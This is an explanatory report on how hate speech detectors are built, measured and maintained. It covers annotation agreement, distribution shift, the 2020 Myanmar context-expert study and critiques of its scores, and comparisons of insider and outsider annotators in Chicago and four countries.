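# Human involvement in maintaining automated hate speech detectors

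## How a hate speech detector is built, and why it may need upkeep

A hate speech detector is a program that scores or labels posts by whether they attack people because of a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Social media companies use detectors because their users write more than any staff could read. Researchers and civil society groups use them to track hostility towards minorities, for instance before an election. Every detector relies on people to decide what counts as hateful and to label the posts used to train or test it. It is less clear how much of this work has to continue after launch. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when people's labels, checks or decisions continue to feed back into it.

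### From a definition to a score

Building a hate speech detector starts with defining hate speech, and there is no single definition. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes it as language that humiliates or attacks people over attributes such as race, religion or gender, but adds that what counts varies with law and culture. US law protects hate speech as free speech, while many other countries single out attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. Platforms' rules also differ. In the rules quoted in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), Twitter's list of protected characteristics included age and Facebook's did not, so an attack on pensioners as a group broke Twitter's rule but not Facebook's.

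Developers must then turn the definition into guidelines that different people can apply in the same way. Nkemelu and colleagues, who built a detector for Burmese, told their annotators that calling the Burmese military corrupt is not hate speech, because an army is not a protected group. Much of the practical advice on this stage comes from industry. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on the experience of more than 30 project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. It recommends a pilot to test the guidelines, a training period for annotators, and a steady supply of "gold" tasks (at least 5% of the work) that managers have already answered. It also suggests having two or more annotators label some items independently and reviewing any disagreements.

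Developers then train the program on the labelled posts. It predicts a label for each post and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to bring its predictions closer to the actual labels. Developers today usually start with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, then train it further on the labelled posts. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and it produces a fine-tuned classifier. The classifier gives each new post a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system flags posts that score above a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold flags more hateful posts but also more harmless ones.

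A classifier trained on examples "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). If the written rules change, somebody must change the examples and train the classifier again. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio company Spotify, notes that it is often impractical to relabel old posts after the rules are revised.

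Developers can also build a detector with a large language model (LLM), a general text model such as GPT-5.2, which can take the rules as text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the input combines an instruction, the policy and the post, and the model's output yields a probability that the post violates the policy. The detector still produces a score, but developers can change its rules by editing the policy text.

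This flexibility has drawbacks. According to Palla and colleagues, even replacing paragraphs with bullet points can alter an LLM's decisions. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its own policy-reading models, which are also slower and more expensive to run. Fine-tuned classifiers are less flexible, though. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a system in which an LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group or is hostile, and a small decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. The fine-tuned models usually did better on the dataset their training posts came from, but the checklist held up better on datasets whose makers had defined and labelled hate differently.

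### Measuring the detector, and measuring the people

Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 are hateful, and that a detector flags 150 posts, half of them correctly.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,825 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 75 / 150, or 50%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 75 / 100, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

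F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector gets right, would be almost useless here. The detector errs on 100 posts and scores 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would score the same.

All these figures depend on a gold set of posts whose human labels are treated as correct. If two careful people cannot agree on those labels, the score means little, so researchers also measure annotator agreement. Raw agreement is the share of posts that both people label the same way. Like accuracy, it can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Two annotators who each label a random 1% of posts as hateful will agree on about 98% of posts (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01). If each labeled a random half as hateful, they would agree on about 50%.

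Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nkemelu and colleagues give an extreme example in which one of 100 posts is hateful. One annotator labels only that post hateful and the other marks all 100 as harmless, so they agree on 99% of the posts. Chance agreement is also 99% (1.00 × 0.99 + 0.00 × 0.01), so kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is similar but works for any number of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

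Kappa can be low when one category is rare, even if annotators agree on most cases. In a veterinary study, *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, or 88%, but nearly all the eyes fell into one category and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between the categories, kappa rose to 0.77. Critics therefore call the measure too conservative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa gives no credit to annotators who agree because they correctly see that most cases belong to one class. A low kappa on hate speech may mean that the labels were poor or just that hate was rare. One remedy is to report agreement for each category separately.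 For the dogs' eyes, it was 94% for the common category and 22% for the rare one.

### What can change after launch

Once a detector is in use, the posts it classifies may start to differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call this domain shift, or drift when the passage of time causes it. If x is a post and y is its correct label, three quantities can change.

P(x), the mix of posts, can change while what counts as an insult stays the same. A forum whose members argued about an election in spring may talk about a pandemic by summer, in different words. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online machine learning textbook, illustrates this kind of change with a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

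P(y) is the prevalence of hate, or how common it is. In the textbook example of a change in P(y), a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Such a change can make a detector much less precise. Suppose hate in the example above falls from 100 posts in 10,000 to 20, and the detector still treats hateful and harmless posts exactly as before. It now catches 15 of the 20 and raises about 76 false alarms. Recall is still 75%, but precision has dropped from 50% to about 17%.

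P(y|x) is the probability that a post counts as hateful, given what it says. It changes when a neutral word becomes a slur or when a platform changes its rules. For example, if a platform adds age to its list of protected characteristics, the label for a post demanding that old people be kept off the roads changes from not hateful to hateful, even though the text is the same.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that the three are not fully separate. Suppose a word appears in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of all posts are hateful, about 9% of the posts containing the word are hateful; if 5% are, the figure is about 34%. The change in prevalence alone changes P(y|x), the probability that a post containing the word is hateful, even though the rules for what counts as hateful stay the same. According to the paper, the hardest case for any learning system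 is when the boundary of the category itself moves.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a change in the rules can affect a detector. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, 20 expert moderators labelled 50,000 public posts for hostility between men and women, on four levels of risk. The researchers then modelled a rule revision that added exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts but left the posts themselves the same. A fine-tuned model's precision, averaged over the four levels, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%. Because nothing else differed, the comparison isolates the effect of the rules. However, the topic is narrower than hate speech and the revision was large, changing a fifth of all labels, so the results do not predict how much performance would fall in an ordinary year.

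### The case for upkeep, and the case against

Advocates of human involvement propose three jobs for people after launch. Annotation means labelling new posts so that developers can retrain the detector, sometimes through active learning, in which the model selects the posts that people should label next. Drift monitoring means noticing when language, topics or events have changed. Performance review means labelling a fresh sample and comparing the labels with the detector's output. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how rare hate speech is. Tseng and colleagues tell managers to budget for monitoring and quality checks "in perpetuity". This is practitioners' advice, and they did not measure what happens to projects that ignore it.

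The argument behind these jobs has four steps:

1. Language and rules change.
2. A detector that stays fixed therefore loses accuracy.
3. Nobody can see or repair the loss without new human judgments.
4. Some of those judgments must come from people who know the context.

Few dispute that language and rules change. *A Review of Challenges in Machine Learning based Automated Hate Speech Detection* (Velankar, Patil and Joshi, 2022) describes users who swap letters for symbols to get past filters, and Nkemelu and colleagues report that new hate terms appear quickly as political concerns shift. These changes do not necessarily make a detector less accurate, since new topics may leave most of the old cues intact. Finding out how much accuracy a given detector loses in a given year requires measuring it.

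The claim that new judgments are indispensable has a mathematical basis. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the hypothetical example of everyone starting to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The pictures stay the same, so inspecting them could not reveal that the classifier is now always wrong. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, given labelled old data and unlabelled new data, one can work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if one's assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine P(y|x) there. If only P(x) has changed, and the new posts are of kinds that also occurred in the old data, reweighting the old labelled posts to match the new mix is enough. A similar correction works if only P(y) has changed. But Garg and colleagues also construct a case in which the same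 unlabelled data fits either assumption and the two corrections give different error rates.

They still proposed a way to estimate accuracy without labels. Their method sets a confidence threshold on the old data, then counts the share of new items above it. On a range of image and text benchmarks, it predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. It would miss a change in the rules alone, because neither the posts nor the classifier's confidence in its answers would change.

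The fourth step is choosing who labels the posts. Nkemelu and colleagues use the term "context experts" for their Burmese annotators, meaning people recruited for their lived knowledge of the society in which the speech occurs. They say that such people can notice when topics drift or when users find new ways to disguise hate, but they did not test this. Velankar and colleagues observe that annotators from different regions and backgrounds read the same post differently. If so, the choice of annotator affects the labels, though this does not show that a context expert's labels are better.

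The opposing view is that better models and automatic labels can do most of this work. The theorem requires information about the new labels, but it does not require that a human supply it. An LLM that takes a revised rule as text could relabel the old posts, use them to retrain a classifier that needs less compute, and grade the result. OpenAI reports that it can change a policy faster with its internal policy-reading tool than by retraining a classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives both public versions an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation test and between 79% and 80% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. Neither test is about hate speech alone, and the results date from October 2025, so newer models may well do better. Lu and colleagues avoided retraining in a different way. Their system classifies each post using the labels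 of the most similar cases in a stored library. After the rule revision, they edited the labels in the library, and average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%.

These automatic systems still depend on people. OpenAI trained its internal tool by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, and moderators supplied the labels in the Xiaohongshu library. The same experiment also tested a mid-sized open LLM without such help, giving it the policy in its prompt but no examples. After the revision, its precision fell only about four points, from roughly 50% to 46%, while the fine-tuned model's fell about twelve. The fine-tuned model was still far more precise. A stronger LLM might close the gap, but somebody would still need labels to check whether it had. Palla and colleagues note that checks on whether a prompt conveys a policy's intent often rely on human-labelled posts or expert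 judgment. A second LLM could do the checking instead, but if both models misread the rules in the same way, the mistake would be counted as a correct answer.

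## Myanmar, 2020: local experts build a detector before an election

In the months before Myanmar's November 2020 general election, Nkemelu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a detector for hate speech in Burmese with the help of eight people living in Myanmar. They worked remotely because of the pandemic, in partnership with the Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections, and the New Myanmar Foundation, a local group whose election observers the Carter Center had supported since at least 2017. The researchers concluded that such "context experts" are central to tackling hate speech in languages with few digital resources. The project was small, and they published enough detail for readers to check much of the arithmetic behind that conclusion.

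### Facebook's record in Myanmar

Violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, escalated in August 2017, and more than 750,000 people fled. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that hate speech and disinformation on Facebook played a significant part. Local groups had been warning the company for years. According to *The MAIEI Learning Community Report* (2021), Facebook had one Burmese-language content monitor in 2013 and raised the number to 100 only after the UN and the international press criticised it. Writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) announced that 99 reviewers were in place and accepted a consultancy's finding that the company had not done enough. (Facebook's parent company, Meta, later moved to replace human reviewers with AI.) According to the Coconuts article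 *Facebook must act to stop incitement ahead of 2020 Myanmar poll*, the same consultants thought that Facebook's link to the abuses "should not be overestimated" and that the state bore ultimate responsibility. They also expected the 2020 election to be a flashpoint.

Facebook invested in software as well as staff. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, and by the third quarter of 2018 that share was 63%. *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar's 2020 Election* (Frankel, 2020) put the figure at 83% for the first quarter of 2020 and 97.8% for the second, while the number of items Facebook acted on rose from 51,000 to 280,000. These percentages do not measure recall because they leave out every hateful post that neither the software nor a user caught, so a company could report 98% and still miss most of the hate. The totals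 alone also do not show whether the fivefold jump in one quarter came from more hate, better software or a lower threshold for acting.

In September 2020 Facebook went further, announcing in *Additional Steps to Protect Myanmar's 2020 Election* (2020) that it would sharply reduce the distribution of posts its software flagged as likely hate speech. So the Georgia Tech team was trying to find out how a small group outside the company could build a Burmese detector, rather than to build the first one.

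### Who counts as a context expert

The term "context expert" comes from community work. Attygalle (2017), in *The Context Experts*, a paper for the Tamarack Institute in Canada, credits it to Brenda Zimmerman, whom she heard use it at a conference in 2015. Context experts are "people with lived experience of the situation", while "content experts" are professionals and leaders with formal knowledge and power. Attygalle warns against token consultation and distinguishes buy-in, where people approve someone else's plan, from ownership, where they make and carry out their own. In one of her examples, the Belgian federal administration hired people who had lived in poverty to improve its services for the poor, after three years of part-time training. She presents her cases as examples of good practice and does not measure whether context experts made better decisions than others would have.

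Nkemelu and colleagues wanted their recruits to have "a sense of ownership" and called them "context experts", but they used the term more loosely than Attygalle, who meant people who know a problem because it has happened to them. The recruits for the Myanmar project were native Burmese speakers with an interest in politics. The researchers report that five were women and three were men, but not whether any belonged to the Rohingya or another targeted minority. A member of the Buddhist majority may know the slurs and the politics very well and still disagree with a Rohingya reader about what is demeaning.

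The local partners advertised for recruits on popular Facebook pages about politics and society. The project manager interviewed the first 12 people who answered, asking about political issues and their computer skills. The project took on eight, paid them, and gave each a laptop and an internet connection. After an introductory meeting, they had one training session, a 90-minute video call in Burmese led by a specialist in Myanmar politics.

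The labelling rules combined the UN's definition of hate speech with Facebook's list of protected characteristics. Legal experts in Yangon reviewed a draft and asked for a complete list of those characteristics, because a few examples would leave too much to each annotator's discretion. They also asked for a rule that an attack on a politician's religion counts as hate speech but an attack on their decisions or ideology does not. The researchers made both changes. The legal experts were also concerned that "attack" and "demeaning" are hard to define, especially when the hostility is implicit, because much depends on how the recipient takes it. For these judgments, the researchers relied on the competence of the context experts, who had received 90 minutes of training.

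### From a list of slurs to 5,646 posts

Hate speech is too rare to find by reading posts at random, so the team searched for known hate terms. It started with 128 Burmese terms from Hatebase, an online collection that volunteers contribute to. Three of the context experts removed 56 terms that depended too much on context and would have brought in many harmless posts, which left 72. An outsider with a dictionary would struggle to make this selection. It is probably the most convincing use of local knowledge in the study, though nobody measured how many harmless posts it kept out.

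While the work was under way, Phandeeyar, a technology organisation in Myanmar, released 88 terms it had gathered by tracking hate speech about COVID-19. Only two terms appeared in both lists, and merging them gave a list of 158. Either list alone would therefore have missed much of the vocabulary, and the merged list may well have missed some too.

The researchers and context experts then chose public Facebook pages and groups about politics and society. They used CrowdTangle, a Facebook service that gave researchers access to public posts, to download 43,996 posts from October 2018 to June 2020 that contained a listed term. Most were duplicates, because CrowdTangle supplied the same post again with updated reaction counts. The team removed these, along with bare links, empty shares and posts of fewer than three syllables, which left 5,646 posts. They shuffled the remaining posts because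 an annotator who reads several from the same page in a row may start to label them all alike.

For four days, the eight annotators worked in pairs, with both partners independently labelling the same 100 posts each day. The partners then discussed their disagreements on a call with the training facilitator. After the fourth day, the team divided the remaining posts among the annotators to label alone. At most 1,600 posts therefore had two independent labels, and at least 4,046, or 72%, had only one.

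All 5,646 posts in the finished dataset were selected because they contained a known hate term, but only about 225 of them, just under 4%, were hateful. This is good evidence that a word list alone cannot identify hate speech. It also shows how much work it takes to find each hateful example by hand.

### What the annotators agreed on

Average raw agreement within the pairs rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth. Nkemelu and colleagues preferred this percentage to kappa because hateful posts were rare. But rare labels also inflate raw agreement, and their published counts for each annotator suggest that this happened here. The eight annotators labeled 36% of posts hateful on the first day, then 6%, 2% and 5% on the next three days, after the first round of discussion. The posts were in random order, so the share of hateful posts is unlikely to have fallen that much. The annotators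 had become much stricter about what they called hateful, which by itself raises raw agreement.

Each pair's totals show how much agreement to expect by chance. On the first day, for example, one member of the first pair called 60 of 100 posts hateful and the other called 76 hateful. Their chance agreement was 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.24, or about 55%. The same calculation for all four pairs, combined with the average raw agreement, gives these estimates:

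| | First day | Fourth day |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled hateful | 36% | 5% |
| Raw agreement | 68.75% | 93% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 59% | about 90% |
| Kappa | about 0.24 | about 0.31 |
| Agreement on the hateful category | about 56% | about 35% |

Nkemelu and colleagues report the raw agreement. The chance agreement, the kappas and the last row are estimates based on their published totals, which contain small errors (one annotator's labels for the fourth day add up to 102). Raw agreement rose by 24 percentage points, but by these estimates chance agreement rose by 31 and kappa improved only slightly.

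The last row gives the share of all "hateful" labels that the annotator's partner matched. On the fourth day the annotators gave 43 such labels, and partners can have matched only about 15 of them, on seven or eight posts. In one pair, one person marked two posts hateful and the other marked none, so their kappa was exactly 0 even though they agreed on 98% of posts.

The labels may still have improved. On the first day the annotators may have flagged anything rude or hostile, against the guidelines, in which case they were right to become stricter. Nkemelu and colleagues also note that sometimes only a few of the context experts knew the history behind a post, and the discussions let them share it. But the facilitator took part in those discussions, so the pairs may have converged on the facilitator's opinion. To tell which explanation was right, the team would have needed posts with answers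 fixed in advance, like the "gold" tasks that Tseng and colleagues recommend.

If partners still matched only about a third of each other's hateful labels on the last day of training, many labels on the other 4,046 posts probably depended on who read the post.

### Why 0.92 may be too good

To train the detector, the team first converted posts from Zawgyi, a Burmese font encoding incompatible with the international Unicode standard. It then used software to split the text into words, since Burmese does not consistently put spaces between them. The team also discarded posts written mainly in other languages, so the detector would be of little use for hate speech in Myanmar's minority languages.

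The researchers chose fairly simple methods that would also work where large pre-trained language models were unavailable. A support vector machine (SVM) finds a boundary between hateful and harmless posts based on the words they contain. A balanced random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. FastText is a small, fast classifier that also uses fragments of words. The team trained each method with and without oversampling, which adds examples of the rare class to the training data, most simply by copying existing ones.

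| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SVM, oversampled | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Balanced random forest, oversampled | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| FastText | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| FastText, oversampled | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The plain SVM's scores match those of a program that labels every post harmless, if the figures are macro-averages. A macro-average is the mean of the score for hateful posts and the score for harmless ones. When 96% of posts are harmless, such a program has a precision of 0.96, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.98 on harmless posts, and 0 for all three on hateful posts. Its macro-averages are therefore 0.48, 0.50 and 0.49.

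Nkemelu and colleagues do not state how they averaged their scores, but their balanced random forest has an F1 below both its precision and its recall. This cannot happen for a single class, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and so lies between them. Members of the same lab obtained nearly the same SVM scores in a study of Ethiopian Twitter users, *Why So Inflammatory?* (Nguyen, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2022), which specifies macro-averaging. It reports a precision of 0.478, a recall of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.489 for the SVM. The SVM's accuracy was 95.6%, which is also the share of users in that study who did not spread inflammatory content.

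If the Burmese scores are also macro-averages, they imply that plain FastText caught only about a quarter of hateful posts, though roughly seven in ten of its flags were correct. By the same calculation, the balanced random forest caught close to 80% of hateful posts, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. A monitoring group could not have relied on either model without a great deal of human checking.

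Oversampling the hateful posts raised FastText's F1 from 0.69 to 0.92. Whether the improvement is real depends on whether Nkemelu and colleagues set aside the test posts before oversampling, which they do not say. The test is fair if they did so and then copied only the training posts. Balancing 225 hateful posts against about 5,400 harmless ones takes about 24 copies of each hateful post. If they made the copies first and then held out a fifth of the data for testing, practically every hateful test post would also have a copy in the training data, and the model could get it right by memorizing it.

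Other researchers have made this mistake. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), re-examined two Twitter hate speech detectors with published F1 scores above 90%. One detector's developers had oversampled before splitting the data, and the other's had used the test posts when working out the model's features. After Arango and colleagues corrected the errors, both detectors scored below 80%. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) describes the same problem in medicine. The researchers re-ran eleven studies and came close to the published results only when they oversampled before the split.

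Copying first would also have made the test set about half hateful, which raises a detector's measured precision even if it has memorized none of the posts. Suppose a detector classifies 92% of hateful posts and 92% of harmless posts correctly. Its precision would be 92% on a balanced test set. On the original 5,646 posts, it would catch 207 of the 225 hateful ones and raise about 434 false alarms, for a precision of about 32%. Precision and recall are almost equal in all three oversampled rows, which is typical of a balanced test set. This is a reason to suspect that the copying came first, but it is far from proof.

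### The check on live posts

In a more realistic test, the researchers collected new posts from Facebook, ran their best model on them and asked the context experts to label a sample. They then showed the experts the model's decisions and discussed the disagreements. The model had flagged harmless posts that contained words common in hateful ones, and it had missed hateful posts that lacked the usual slurs.

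The detector missed hateful posts that contained no term from the list because every post the team had collected for training contained one. A test set drawn from the same collection could not have revealed this problem. People found it by looking at new material, which is the study's best evidence for keeping humans involved after training.

The researchers do not report how many live posts the experts checked or how often the model was wrong. Either figure would have helped settle the doubts about the score of 0.92. Their procedure called for further data work and training after the check, but they give no results for a retrained model, so it is unclear whether the experts' criticism improved the detector.

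### Untested claims

Nkemelu and colleagues make a practical case for local annotators that does not depend on the quality of the labels. Crowdsourcing companies do not cover every language, and the researchers who build a detector often cannot read the posts. In Myanmar somebody had to read Burmese. The stronger claim is that people with lived knowledge of a society label better than others who merely know the language. The study had no comparison group, such as translators or Burmese speakers abroad, and so cannot support it. (Researchers in Chicago and elsewhere have compared insiders with other annotators.)

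The small overlap between the two lists of hate terms is the closest thing to evidence that context experts can spot drift. New slurs from the pandemic could explain it, but the two organisations also collected words in different ways, so their lists might have differed even without new slurs.

The training posts ended in June 2020, the election took place in November, and the army seized power in February 2021. In an update to his post that week, Frankel wrote that Facebook was treating the situation as an emergency and reducing the distribution of content that praised the coup. By April, according to *The MAIEI Learning Community Report*, the company had a policy specific to Myanmar against praising violence by the security forces or protesters. Both the topics and the platform's rules had changed within ten months of the last training post, which made the detector's task much harder. Nkemelu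 and colleagues published in 2022 but did not compare the detector's accuracy before and after these events, or check whether the context experts noticed new kinds of hate sooner than a program would have.

The researchers warned of "participation-washing", where a project involves local people for show or to get free labour and advice. Their own annotators were paid and helped to choose the terms and pages, but they knew little about machine learning, and parts of the modelling remained opaque to them. The researchers saw this as a threat to keeping such a project going. The arrangement also falls short of ownership in Attygalle's sense, because a group that can label posts but cannot retrain the model still needs the university when the language changes.

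### What came after

Nkemelu was later more pessimistic about the data. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Daniel Nkemelu* (2025), describes labelling Burmese hate speech as slow and costly, and concludes that it produced too little usable data to support machine learning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an F1 score of 0.92.

His lab next tried generating the examples. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) starts from 3,000 hateful posts in English. In one method, a program masks the target and the slur in each post, translates the rest, and fills the gaps with local targets and slurs. Native speakers supply these from their own knowledge and a sample of local posts. For Hindi, this method needed only 21 target groups, 28 individuals and 19 hate terms.

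Models trained on the synthetic posts did about as well as models trained on the available real ones, and sometimes better. The gains depended on how carefully people had compiled the tables. Local knowledge still mattered, but a few dozen well-chosen entries partly substituted for labels, which had numbered in the thousands in Myanmar. The researchers tested the method in Hindi and Vietnamese but not in Burmese, so it is unknown whether it would have rescued the original project. People would also need to update the tables as new targets and slurs appear.

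The thesis also evaluated a machine learning system that helped people monitor social media during the 2020 election. After the monitors began using it, the proportion of actionable hate posts among those they flagged rose significantly. This measure is more useful to a civil society group than an F1 score because it reflects the combined work of people and software. But the proportion may also have risen because hate speech increased as the vote approached or because the monitors improved with practice. In its *Preliminary Statement on the 2020 Myanmar General Elections*, the Carter Center reported that its own monitoring had found substantial election-related disinformation, often containing hate speech against minorities or women. A second group of monitors working without the software during the same weeks would help separate its effect from that of a busier campaign.

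## Do people with inside knowledge label differently? Chicago and four countries

The Myanmar study did not compare its context experts with other annotators. A team at Columbia University did, using tweets by young people in Chicago, and found a large difference on one of three labels: aggression, loss (such as grief over a death) and substance use. None of these is hate speech, since a threat against a rival gang does not target a protected group. But the task was similar to labeling hate speech, because much of the hostility was in a code that outsiders might not know.

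### Two residents and two students

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, used 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users, whom they found through the Twitter contacts of Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago gang member who died in 2014 at 17. A local violence prevention organisation chose two Black residents who knew the area's language and gang activity. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach for the organisation. The researchers call them "domain experts", but they were context experts in the sense used for Myanmar.

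The other two annotators were master's students in social work, one Black and one white, with professional experience in areas such as criminal justice and work with young people of colour. The researchers taught them about local gang rivalries, had them observe 20 of the users for a week, and corrected their first 100 labels. The residents learned how to use the software but received no definitions, because the researchers wanted to find out what the residents themselves would call aggression.

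| Share of tweets given each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The two groups were close on loss and substance use but far apart on aggression. At least one resident saw aggression in 23.6% of the tweets, while at least one student saw it in 6.7%. The groups disagreed on 19% of tweets, or about 350, and in 95% of those cases only the residents saw aggression. If the residents were right, the students caught only about a quarter of the aggressive tweets.

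Raw agreement would have hidden this problem, because the students agreed with each other about aggression on 94% of tweets and the residents on only 87%. Kappa, estimated from the published rates, was about 0.23 for the students and 0.53 for the residents.

Hand gestures explain much of the gap. They appeared in 572 of the images, and based on the published rates, those tweets account for roughly 240 of the 350 disagreements. In interviews, the residents said that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to the gang, while "throwing down" the same sign shows contempt for it. The students were not significantly more likely to label a tweet as aggressive when its image contained a gesture. Hiring more students would probably not have exposed the problem, because they would have overlooked the same thing.

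The interviews contain other examples of plain knowledge. One resident recognised a handmade card as a type that prisoners make and send home, which made the picture one of loss. Both residents recognised the faces in a drawing as well-known local rappers who were all dead. The students sometimes misread "asl", which in these tweets meant "as hell". But the residents also admitted to sometimes clicking the wrong label by accident.

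Knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may have flagged more because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have been reluctant to label young Black people as aggressive because doing so could reinforce a stereotype. The two groups could therefore have understood a tweet the same way and still labelled it differently. They also differed in training, and with only two people in each group, it is hard to separate the effect of background from individual habit. The two residents differed by seven percentage points on aggression and also disagreed about tweets with hand gestures.

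Because experts are scarce, the researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict which tweets the two groups would label differently. After 50 tweets, its F1 score was about 0.55, against a baseline of about 0.25. A project could use such a model to send experts the tweets on which their opinion is most likely to matter. However, the model relied on features such as guns and gestures that people had marked by hand in every image, and that work would offset some of the labour saved.

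### Getting experts to explain what they know

Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe how the same project worked with two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. The men wrote explanations of 185 tweets, and the researchers used these explanations to train student annotators. An emoji of clapping hands could refer to shooting someone, for example, and a person might call marijuana by the name of someone he claimed to have killed.

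At first the men did not think of what they knew as expertise, and they left out whatever seemed obvious to them. The researchers had them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gang life, which showed what needed explaining. Such omissions make it hard to write local knowledge into guidelines once and then do without the experts. The students in Patton and colleagues' comparison still flagged far less aggression, even though their training drew on insights from context experts.

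The two men sometimes disagreed about what a tweet meant. Frey and colleagues kept the conflicting readings instead of settling on one correct translation. They also judged the students' training by comparing their interpretations with the experts'. This can show that the students learned to read tweets as the experts do, but not that the experts read them correctly. In a related study, *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), local young people made the final decision when annotators disagreed.

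### Fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya

AI4Dignity, a project of the anthropologist Sahana Udupa and colleagues, moved closer to hate speech and worked on a larger scale. Thirteen independent fact-checkers collected passages from social media and messaging apps in their own countries in 2020 and 2021, and then labelled them. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, describe the resulting dataset of 20,297 passages. All of it is "extreme speech", divided into three types:

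- Derogatory speech is uncivil but should usually stay online. It includes attacks on politicians and the state as well as on protected groups.
- Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group.
- Dangerous speech could plausibly trigger harm. It has to meet five conditions, among them a call for harm and a speaker with a high degree of influence over the audience.

The four teams used these labels very differently.

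| | Passages | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5,109 | 93% | 2% | 4% |
| Germany | 4,999 | 53% | 47% | 0.3% |
| India | 5,008 | 44% | 28% | 27% |
| Kenya | 5,181 | 65% | 20% | 15% |

The German team called 16 passages dangerous and the Indian team 1,361. Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the low German figure to the country's stricter regulation of speech. The German team may also have taken the definition more literally than the others. In Udupa's *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, a German fact-checker asks how anyone could call a passage dangerous without knowing who sent it or how much influence that person had. The project had told the teams not to record anything that identified the sender.

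The table cannot show which explanation is right, because no two teams labelled the same passages. The Brazilian team, for instance, collected its passages from WhatsApp groups, while the Indian team used Facebook and Twitter.

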